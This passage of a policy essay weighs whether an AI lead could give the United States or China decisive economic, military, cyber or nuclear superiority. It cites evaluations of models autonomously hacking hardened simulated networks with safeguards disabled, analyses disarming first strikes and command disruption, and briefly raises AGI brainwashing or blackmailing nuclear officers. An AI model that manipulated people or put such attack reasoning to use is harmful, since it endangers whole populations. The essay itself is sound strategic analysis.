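Sytsma took each simulation that reached a 100-fold gap and reran it with the follower fighting back once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective of two strategies, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, slowing both its research and its use of AI. At medium strength, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 6 per cent of the cases with an intelligence explosion and 68 per cent of those without one. The strongest version raised those figures to 12 and 93 per cent. The other strategy, limiting the leader's access to other countries' markets,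 worked much less well, preventing the gap in under 1 per cent of the cases with an intelligence explosion at any strength.

Sytsma infers that a follower has to act early, especially against an intelligence explosion. This is sensible advice, but the contrast between 6 and 68 per cent depends heavily on how weak he made the policy. Medium-strength denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.04, a figure he doesn't estimate from any real policy. It can therefore stop technology from reinforcing itself only if λ₁ started below 0.04, which is true of just 8 per cent of the positive values he drew. The 68 per cent is also uncertain, because only about 80 simulations reached a 100-fold gap without an intelligence explosion.

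China may also be unable to carry out this strategy. The policies resemble American export controls, but in the model the follower imposes them on the leader. China has restricted exports of rare earths, but the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. The United States, which is currently ahead, is therefore best placed to use full-stack denial.

### Human labour, population and allies

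Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, although it might take longer to develop. But his formulas there cover only cases in which enough AI can always make up for a shortage of people. Demirer and colleagues found something closer to the opposite for software developers today. If a few human tasks remain essential, every feedback loop that runs through deployment gets weaker. AGI might remove those bottlenecks, so the assumption is not necessarily an error, but it requires very capable AI.

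The equations also measure income per person, but power depends more on a country's total output. Sytsma switches between the two as if the blocs had equal populations. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an American lead of 100 to 1 per person would be only about 25 to 1 in total. At market exchange rates, Americans already produce about six times as much per person as the Chinese do, which is more than the fivefold gap at which Sytsma's follower starts to fight back. But his simulations start with the blocs equal, so AI creates the fivefold gap in them.

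Neither bloc in the model can gain or lose allies, which could bias the results in either direction. If one side were pulling away, worried countries might join the other, as Davidson's trading blocs would, or they might join the leader because it would have the best AI to share. The blocs also do not trade goods and services with each other. Sytsma notes that if the leader sold AI-intensive products to the follower, both might benefit, but the follower might also have less reason to develop its own.

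### Smaller gaps in conventional models

Economists who treat AI as an ordinary source of productivity growth expect much smaller differences. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an International Monetary Fund model of the world economy and estimates how much AI would raise each region's productivity, based on the kinds of jobs people do there, the region's preparedness for AI, and its access to the technology. Over ten years, AI raises American output by 5.6 per cent in the optimistic scenario and 1.9 per cent in the cautious one, more than in any other region. China's gain is near the middle because the country is well prepared but relies more on manufacturing, where AI can help with fewer jobs. Even if China gained nothing, the optimistic scenario would raise American output relative to China's by only 5.6 per cent.

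The US lead might not show up when the two economies are compared in dollars. Much of the US gain would come in services such as education and health care, which the country exports little of. Cerutti and colleagues find that cheaper services could push down the value of the dollar. The United States could then produce more while its economy looked smaller relative to China's at market exchange rates.

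Like Sytsma's, these results depend on the economists' assumptions. Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI makes the world economy only 0.8 to 2.4 per cent more productive over a decade, so their results could not have shown a runaway lead. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF exercise in which experts assumed very rapid progress in AI over five years. The gains were substantial but uneven whether adoption was slow or fast, and the experts thought economies of scale in computing and data could produce "winner-take-most" dynamics. The exercise did not estimate how far apart the United States and China would end up.

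Most other work compares rich countries with poor ones. Nova News reports WTO simulations in which AI raises incomes by about 14 per cent in richer economies by 2040, but only 8 per cent in poorer ones. If the poorer economies halved the gap in digital infrastructure and adopted AI more widely, they would gain about as much as the rich, according to eTrade for all. Anthropic (2025) found that people in richer countries use Claude far more. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would suggest, while India's was about a quarter of what its population would suggest. Such figures support the worry that AI could reverse decades of convergence, but they are weak evidence about China, which has good digital infrastructure and its own AI companies.

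*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) compares the two countries directly by simulating how AI spreads through each economy. The United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI mainly assists human workers. When AI produces things independently, the number of AI agents and their abilities matter more, and China has considerable potential to catch up. This is almost the reverse of Sytsma's result, in which the leader can pull away when AI replaces workers. In the simulation, China's number of AI agents grows rapidly, whereas Sytsma's follower falls behind in hardware as it falls behind in income. China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, so it would need many more to run that many agents.

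## Whether AI would bring conventional and cyber superiority

AI could help a country win wars without first making it richer. AI could plan operations, interpret intelligence, control large numbers of drones, invent better weapons, or attack the enemy's computers. Any of these might decide a non-nuclear war.

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist writing for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI would bring some military advantages but would help the first country to build it less than people expect. He starts from how hard it already is for one great power to defeat another decisively, since opponents adapt and weapons run out. If leaders agreed with him, they would have little reason to rush or to keep their AI secret, and their rivals would have little reason to attack before the AI was ready.

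### Planning and intelligence

AI could compare thousands of satellite images and simulate thousands of operations overnight. In an April commentary, CNAS (2026) says AI could dramatically change the "cognitive speed and scale of warfare".

Weisiger replies that even a perfect planner would often lose, because a sensible enemy is unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads, and the defender has enough mines for one. If the defender picks the road by coin toss, even the best planner will choose the mined road half the time. AI that could detect the mines would help much more, so better intelligence about the enemy may matter more than better planning.

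Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940. Germany tricked the Allies into sending their forces to the Low Countries, then attacked through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. AGI might find the best plan available, but that plan would still be a gamble. Terrain and preparation matter too. Troops who spread out, hide and give up ground slowly are very hard to break through, and even the best way past them may bring heavy losses.

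This shows that AGI would not win every time, but it might still win much more often than people do. Poker players also try to be unpredictable, yet in 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Luck could easily outweigh skill in the few wartime decisions as large as the attack through the Ardennes, but a slight edge could add up over many thousands of small engagements.

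The enemy would also look for the AI's weaknesses. Current models solve very hard problems but make elementary mistakes, and Weisiger expects a military AGI to have similar blind spots, especially when it is new. CNAS adds that language models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. An army could have people check the AI's orders, but this would reduce some of the speed that made the AI useful.

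### Drones in large numbers

AI lets one person direct many drones, and lets drones find targets without a radio link that the enemy can jam. Weisiger grants that swarms moving faster than people can react might overwhelm local defences. But he points out that both sides in Ukraine have countered drones with jammers and even simple nets. Any weapon that works well becomes the enemy's main target, so an army needs a constant supply of replacements.

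A larger force can beat one with better weapons. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, measures a force's strength as the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. An army with half as many drones as its enemy needs drones four times as good to match it. If China turned its 1.7-fold lead in manufacturing into 1.7 times as many drones, American drones would have to be about 2.9 times as good. The law assumes that every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, which is rarely true, but it shows why better software might not make up for having fewer drones.

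AI can improve the aim of missile interceptors, but a military still needs enough of them, and the United States has already had trouble with supply. According to a summary in CNAS's *Featured Reports*, the war with Iran took a "tremendous toll" on American munitions and used up over half of the stock of high-end missile interceptors.

SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) agrees that opponents adapt, but concludes that the side that adapts fastest will crush the other. Faster adaptation is a lasting advantage only if the enemy's adaptation does not speed up too. Suppose an army updates its drones every eight weeks, and the enemy needs six weeks to learn to jam each new version. The drones are then useless for two weeks out of every eight. If AI lets the army update them every four weeks, the enemy never catches up. But if the enemy's AI then cuts the time it needs from six weeks to three, the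 drones are useless for one week in four, the same share of the time as before.

Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, argues that cheap drones and AI are spreading too widely to give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. He says even small states can now use drones and AI to hit American forces.

A country can also waste its lead by adopting AI slowly. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the US military can take over a year to certify a supplier and its model. Chinese models usually trail American ones by less than that, so an American army using a certified model could face a Chinese army using a better one.

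### Faster weapons research

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest claim for AI in conventional war, arguing that automated weapons research could give the leader an edge like the coalition's over Iraq in 1991. Spending on AI makes this somewhat easier to imagine. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes an OpenAI paper suggesting that private spending on AI development may now exceed nearly every country's military research budget.

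*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) suggests that technology alone may not explain the US victory in the Gulf War. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s-era tanks without the Army's newest sights, guns and armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In mock battles in the Mojave Desert, American units with the Army's best tank nearly always lost to skilled opponents simulating the Soviet-designed T-72, a tank Iraq also used.

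Biddle argues that the coalition's technology was so deadly because Iraq made serious mistakes. Even the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles gave away the tanks' positions, and American shells went straight through the sand. The Guard's forward posts also failed to warn of the ground attack, so many crews were not in their tanks when it began.

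To test this explanation, Biddle used a detailed computer reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting. The US Army and a research institute reran the battle with some of the Iraqi mistakes corrected, or without some of the American technology.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning | 5 |
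| As in 1991 | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles, even with all their technology. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but has much less effect when both are skilled. A Chinese army that avoided Iraq's mistakes could therefore do far better than Iraq did, even against much better weapons.

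But the table also partly supports Aschenbrenner. A defender who corrected only one of the two mistakes was still annihilated, so an army facing a large technological lead has to be nearly perfect, which few armies are. A larger lead might defeat even a perfect defence. The best-trained army of 1914 could not have defended itself against the bombers of 1991. The simulation covers a single desert battle with the technology of its day, so it can't rule out a similar gap between an army with superintelligence and one without it.

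To turn an eight-month lead in AI into a 20- to 30-year lead in weapons, the leader would have to do weapons research 30 to 45 times as fast as usual. It would then have better designs, but it would still have to turn them into weapons. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew almost ten years before it bombed Baghdad in 1991. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, a companion to Weisiger's essay, argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if armed forces integrated it into their capabilities. A country with a lead of only months would probably gain most from better software for weapons it already had.

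China has also had more than thirty years to learn from Iraq's defeat. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) says the main lesson China's armed forces drew was that the different services had to fight together. They may have paid too little attention to skill, but they have had time to correct that. A country surprised by a rival's superintelligence might have only months to adapt.

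### Cyber attack

A country with a short lead in AI could best exploit it through cyber attacks, because they need no new factories. Weisiger also considers cyber attack the most plausible area for AGI to outperform people by a wide margin.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber capabilities by asking them to take over simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack that would take a person about 20 hours, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Both networks were small and had nobody defending them.

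AISI then built a network with stronger security and no planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The newer of the two typically took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

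OpenAI had already reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to get that rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI was applying its own standard to its own product, but AISI's December results are independent evidence of much the same ability.

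The attack in the December test was still easier than usual. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than intended. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. It also warned that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

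### From breaking in to disabling an army

AISI's test ended when the model controlled the network. In a war, an attacker with that control would still have to learn how the enemy's radars or missile batteries worked, make them fail at the right moment, and keep them disabled long enough for its own forces to take advantage. It could not rehearse on the real equipment without risking discovery.

Many military systems also have no connection to the internet. Weisiger says AGI would have no reliable way around this isolation, known as an air gap. Attackers do sometimes get around it. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant around 2010. But the attackers probably needed someone to carry the worm in, and Iran soon replaced the centrifuges.

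An attack on a whole country's forces would have to work in many places at once. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one air-defence network, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, its chance of disabling 20 on the same night would be only 12 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance for each, it would be 82 per cent. The attacker's chances would be much better if all 20 networks had the same flaw. The attacker also might not need to disable all of them to get its aircraft through.

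No cyber attack has yet disabled a whole society, even though, as Weisiger notes, Russia has had every reason to use everything it has against Ukraine. On the first day of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disrupted a satellite network that Ukraine's forces relied on, and Ukraine kept fighting. This is good evidence about human hackers, but weaker evidence about AI that could attack thousands of targets at once. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions sceptics who similarly point out that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and that its release caused no catastrophe. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and a government preparing for war would have reason to save its best attacks.

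The same models help defenders, because finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it. Defenders also have some advantages, since they can search their own code, which an attacker may never see, and can shut down a system they can't repair. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, and then defenders more widely.

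But a defender has to install the repair as well as find the flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but a navy may not be able to update a ship's software until the ship returns to port. Its ships could stay vulnerable for months after the repair is written. The leader could use this time to attack, or to fix its own systems before its rival has an equally good model. The time a rival needs to catch up may be getting shorter. AISI found in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025.

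### What an advantage around Taiwan would settle

A country can win a regional war without being stronger everywhere. If China invaded Taiwan, its army would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea, where drones and missiles could find and sink its ships. Weisiger expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, which would help Taiwan. But American supplies would have to cross the Pacific to reach the island. If AI helped China enforce a blockade, the defenders could run out of drones, however good their software was.

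A decisive advantage in conventional and cyber warfare could determine who controls Taiwan, which matters for AI because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. But a Chinese victory might deprive American companies of those chips without giving them to Chinese ones, because the fighting could damage the factories, and the countries that supply their machines and parts would probably stop doing so.

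A military victory also would not ensure control of Taiwan's 23 million people. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. He doubts that AI propaganda could persuade people to act against their core interests, and thinks they might resist harder if they suspected they were hearing it.

The losing country would still have its nuclear weapons, its AI companies and most of its industry. It would also have a strong reason to rearm, as China did after watching the Gulf War.

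## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

AI could give one country complete power over the other only if it could overcome the other's nuclear weapons.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) pose a dilemma for people who think the winner of the race to AGI will rule the world. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, they argue, the winner won't, because it still can't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If deterrence fails, everyone is in more danger, whoever wins. Countries would take great risks to keep their weapons usable, and if those efforts failed, the fear of retaliation would no longer keep the peace.

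The second half of the dilemma shows that pursuing the prize would be dangerous, but not that the prize would be small. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that the only country with usable nuclear weapons could demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the globe. A government that expected deterrence to fail would badly want to be first.

### What has to survive

Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed how AI might affect this capability in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They explained that the number of warheads a country owns matters much less than whether enough would survive an attack.

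The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they can't make it give up its small nuclear arsenal. That economic gap is ten times the one Sytsma used to mark an extreme advantage. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon says that before nuclear weapons, a country like North Korea would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. He concludes that even if AGI made a country enormously rich, that country could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed enemy.

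The American and Chinese arsenals are far larger than North Korea's. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US military has about 3,700 warheads. The same group's companion article, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, counts 601 warheads assigned to China's operational forces and says there are probably dozens more for new launchers.

| Launcher | United States | China |
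|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | About 400 missiles, with 400 warheads | Up to 320 new silos for solid-fuel missiles and about 50 for liquid-fuel ones |
| Long-range missiles on trucks | None | More than 100 |
| Submarines | About 220 missiles, with 970 warheads | Six submarines, with up to 12 missiles each |
| Bombers | 43 aircraft, with 300 warheads at their bases | About 20 aircraft |

The American warhead figures come from Kristensen and colleagues' 2024 count, and the launcher figures from a 2022 count in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Chinese silo figures are from the Federation of American Scientists. The other Chinese figures are rougher because, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, China publishes no official data on its nuclear forces. China probably hasn't armed all its new silos yet, but an attacker that couldn't tell which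 ones were empty would have to destroy them all.

China would be much more exposed than the United States to a surprise attack in peacetime. It normally stores its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. The United States always keeps some of its submarines hidden at sea. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, using data from about 2021, puts four or five on constant high alert. At an average of about 80 warheads each, these submarines would still carry 300 to 400 warheads if an attacker destroyed every silo, airfield and port in the country.

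### Finding every weapon

The most direct way to defeat a deterrent is to destroy all of the rival's weapons before it can fire them, which strategists call a splendid first strike. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this by finding the weapons with better sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny drones.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more detailed argument that does not require superintelligence. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he says that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, so the country leading in AI could afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to make such a strike realistic.

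Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern missile submarines are very quiet compared with the ocean around them. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale suggests using radar satellites to look for the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, although the wake is visible only in certain conditions. He also suggests satellites that shine light into the sea, which he says could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. But even in the clearest ocean, a pulse of light that travels 200 metres down and back loses more than 99.9 per cent of its strength.

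A sighting also goes out of date quickly. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres after one hour, and about 30,000 square kilometres after ten. Pimpale therefore thinks the attacker would need underwater drones to follow submarines continuously.

The defender could confuse the drones by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces could protect them. Fearon mentions a suggestion to put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

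From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* also cites a secret American study from 1983, which found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack, but AI could again make one side unusually good at finding the other's submarines. Chinese submarines may be easier to track than American ones because they have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific.

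AI would probably help more against missiles on trucks. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. In peacetime China keeps its trucks in garrisons, where a surprise attack could destroy them. Once they disperse, they can hide in tunnels or under bridges. Their crews can also put up nets and dummy trucks, and they don't need AI as good as the attacker's to do so.

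Silos are easy to find, but their missiles can launch within minutes. A country that launches on warning fires them once its sensors detect an attack, before the first warhead lands. Pimpale argues that missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response.

### How close to perfect?

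Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance, p, of destroying each one. The attacker's chance of destroying all of them is p¹⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
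| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

Against a force of 100 launchers, raising the chance of destroying each one from 90 to 99 per cent would be a major advance, but the attacker would still probably face retaliation. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would have to cut each launcher's chance of surviving to one in 10,000.

But the chances may not be independent. All 100 launchers might depend on the same software, or all of a country's submarines might make the same telltale sound. Suppose the attacker has a 70 per cent chance of finding a flaw that disables every launcher at once. On average, 30 launchers survive, just as they would if the attacker had a separate 70 per cent chance against each. But the attacker now has a 70 per cent chance of disabling all 100, which would be practically impossible with separate chances.

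People who dismiss a disarming strike by multiplying many small chances of failure may therefore be overconfident. But relying on a shared flaw is also very risky for the attacker, because all 100 launchers survive if the attack fails. The defender can increase that risk by using different types of launcher. If silos, trucks and submarines each had a separate flaw, and the attacker had an independent 70 per cent chance of exploiting each, it would have only a 34 per cent chance of disabling all three.

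Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. The US government has long preferred damage limitation, a strategy based on the view that losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20. This strategy makes the most sense when a nuclear war already seems unavoidable. It is a much weaker reason to start one, since few gains would justify losing two cities.

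Even a perfect strike might kill millions of people, which gives leaders another reason not to order one. Pimpale thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, and that countries are willing to start wars on that scale. Countries have started wars that deadly, but none has done so by launching hundreds of nuclear weapons at a great power and risking its own cities if the strike failed.

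### Stopping the order to fire

An attacker could leave the weapons intact and try to stop anyone from ordering their use. Lalwani says the American system for controlling nuclear weapons has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command centres and communication networks. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

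Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a nuclear command system, and also the hardest to assess. AI models have already taken over well-protected simulated networks in AISI's tests, but nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons are not networked, and that the first atomic bombs contained no computers. An attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, because the defender might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack.

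Fearon considers how AGI might get around these defences. A country can counter hacking by isolating its networks more strictly, but AGI might then brainwash or blackmail the officers who run them, or even the country's leaders. Fearon has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be "even a top-five problem" in such a world. He argues that if we assume AGI can do anything we can imagine, no defence will seem good enough. Some limits on AGI are easier to justify, such as its inability to predict a coin toss made in private.

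*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously, predicts that AI will be very good at persuading leaders who have no AI of their own, but that leaders with trusted AI advisers could probably resist. China has its own AI companies, so it would be harder to manipulate this way than a country that had to rely on foreign models.

The effect of disabling the command system would also be temporary, since the weapons would still exist and someone might restore contact with them. The essay suggests that an attacker could use a delay of minutes or hours to hunt down the remaining launchers. The extra time would raise the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher, but the attacker would still have to find them.

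Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Russia reportedly still has it, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Cutting off such a country's leaders could cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

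### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence could let an attacker succeed without destroying every launcher. If a first strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and defences stop 90 per cent of the surviving missiles, each launcher has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a missile through. That is the same chance as with a 99.9 per cent effective strike and no defences. The defences reduce the chance that at least one launcher gets a missile through from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

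Current missile defences are far from able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, and each hit or miss were independent, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. China has more than 50 times that many warheads.

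A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in less than half an hour. It can also release decoys, which are much cheaper than the interceptors needed to destroy them. AI could help the defender predict the missile's path and tell decoys from warheads, but it would have to learn what the decoys look like, and the attacker has a strong incentive to hide or falsify that information.

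Pimpale thinks AI could overcome these problems by making interceptors cheaper than the missiles they target. If AI cut the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, it would go from costing ten times as much as a $1 million missile to costing a tenth as much. At that price, he thinks a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

In this example, AI makes interceptors a hundred times cheaper, although Pimpale estimates that it would generally make military hardware ten times cheaper. Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall only by a factor of about two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to make their rockets and components far more cheaply. Pimpale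 argues that they could, because many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing they require.

AI would also change relative costs only if the other country lacked similar AI. If AI lowered the costs of Chinese missiles and American interceptors equally, neither side would gain. Pimpale expects that a country with a large enough AI lead would take two to five years to develop the ability to disarm its rival. He puts the current American lead at seven months. If China stayed seven months behind, it would get nearly the same savings for most of that time.

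Interceptors in orbit circle the whole planet, so only a few are close enough to hit any one missile soon after its launch. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop a single North Korean missile of a recent type, and many more for a faster one. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles fired together from one region. That might be enough to stop the missiles China had left after a very successful first strike, but not its whole force.

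A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon doubts that a country unable to stop drug smuggling could be sure of keeping out small nuclear weapons. These methods would be slower and less reliable than missiles, but a country with such a shield would have to rule them out before it could feel safe attacking.

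### A plan that nobody can test

Lalwani imagines someone telling the American president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this, and then whether to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it. The military could test individual sensors and missiles but not the whole plan against the real Chinese forces, and AI simulations would be only as good as the information about those forces.

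AI would also help the defender hide. The Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate submarines, and that AI could insert false images into satellite data. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer, however advanced, could combine all the sensor data well enough to guarantee a successful strike. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Even if Geist is wrong, deterrence holds as long as the attacker can't rule out that a few weapons will survive.

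The defender needs time to respond. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn AI progress into military advantage faster than its rival can adapt. China might not notice a sudden improvement in how the United States analyses data it already collects. But an orbital missile shield would be very conspicuous unless disguised. An attacker that relied on surprise would therefore probably have to do without a large missile shield, so its first strike would have to be almost perfect.

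Secrecy also makes it harder to use the advantage without a war, because a leader can't threaten its rival with an ability it keeps secret. Pimpale imagines the leader showing its rival that retaliation is no longer possible, so that the rival gives in without a fight. But once the rival knows, it can start working on countermeasures.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mostly give a country time, and that a country without good AI will eventually lose its deterrent because it can't use that time well. But the essay concludes that the United States probably couldn't undermine China's deterrent. China could use its own AI to strengthen its forces enough to keep the United States unsure of success, which would give China more time to improve them. The essay argues that Russia is more vulnerable because it has almost no AI industry.

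Many of the cheapest countermeasures are dangerous. A country can drive its missile trucks faster, which risks accidents, or let junior officers launch weapons, which risks an unjustified launch. It can also launch on warning of an attack, but there have been several false alarms. Goldstein and Salib imagine a weak state threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and ruin the world's climate, hoping to deter an attack.

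Automatic launch may be the most tempting of these measures, because it would make killing the leaders pointless. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Other nuclear powers promise to keep a human "in the loop", but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not agreed on what this means or how to enforce it. Automatic launch could protect a country against a deliberate attack while making an accidental war more likely.

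AI could create danger before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues that peace depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might attack first or try to sabotage its rival's AI projects. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Better AI could make such a crisis worse, even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

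### What deterrence leaves open

A secure deterrent would protect the loser of the AI race from conquest, but not from many smaller defeats. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States enough to make a nuclear response believable. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win more wars of this kind, and perhaps to start more of them. If the United States lost the race, they say, it could still defend its own territory but would lose "the power to police the globe". China has fewer commitments overseas, so it would give up less if it lost the race.

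Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He thinks conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might accept more risk than the United States because the island matters more to it.

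Conventional strength still matters between nuclear-armed countries. If AI helped the United States sink a Chinese invasion fleet, China would have to choose between accepting defeat and making a nuclear threat that it might not want to carry out. If AI helped China win quickly, the United States would face the same choice. A country can gain a great deal by repeatedly forcing its rival to make that choice.

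*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how this could lead to near-domination. The leader could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, while slowing its rival's economy with hard-to-trace cyberattacks. Or it could outgrow the rival until the rival's government collapsed, as the Soviet government did after decades of an expensive arms race.

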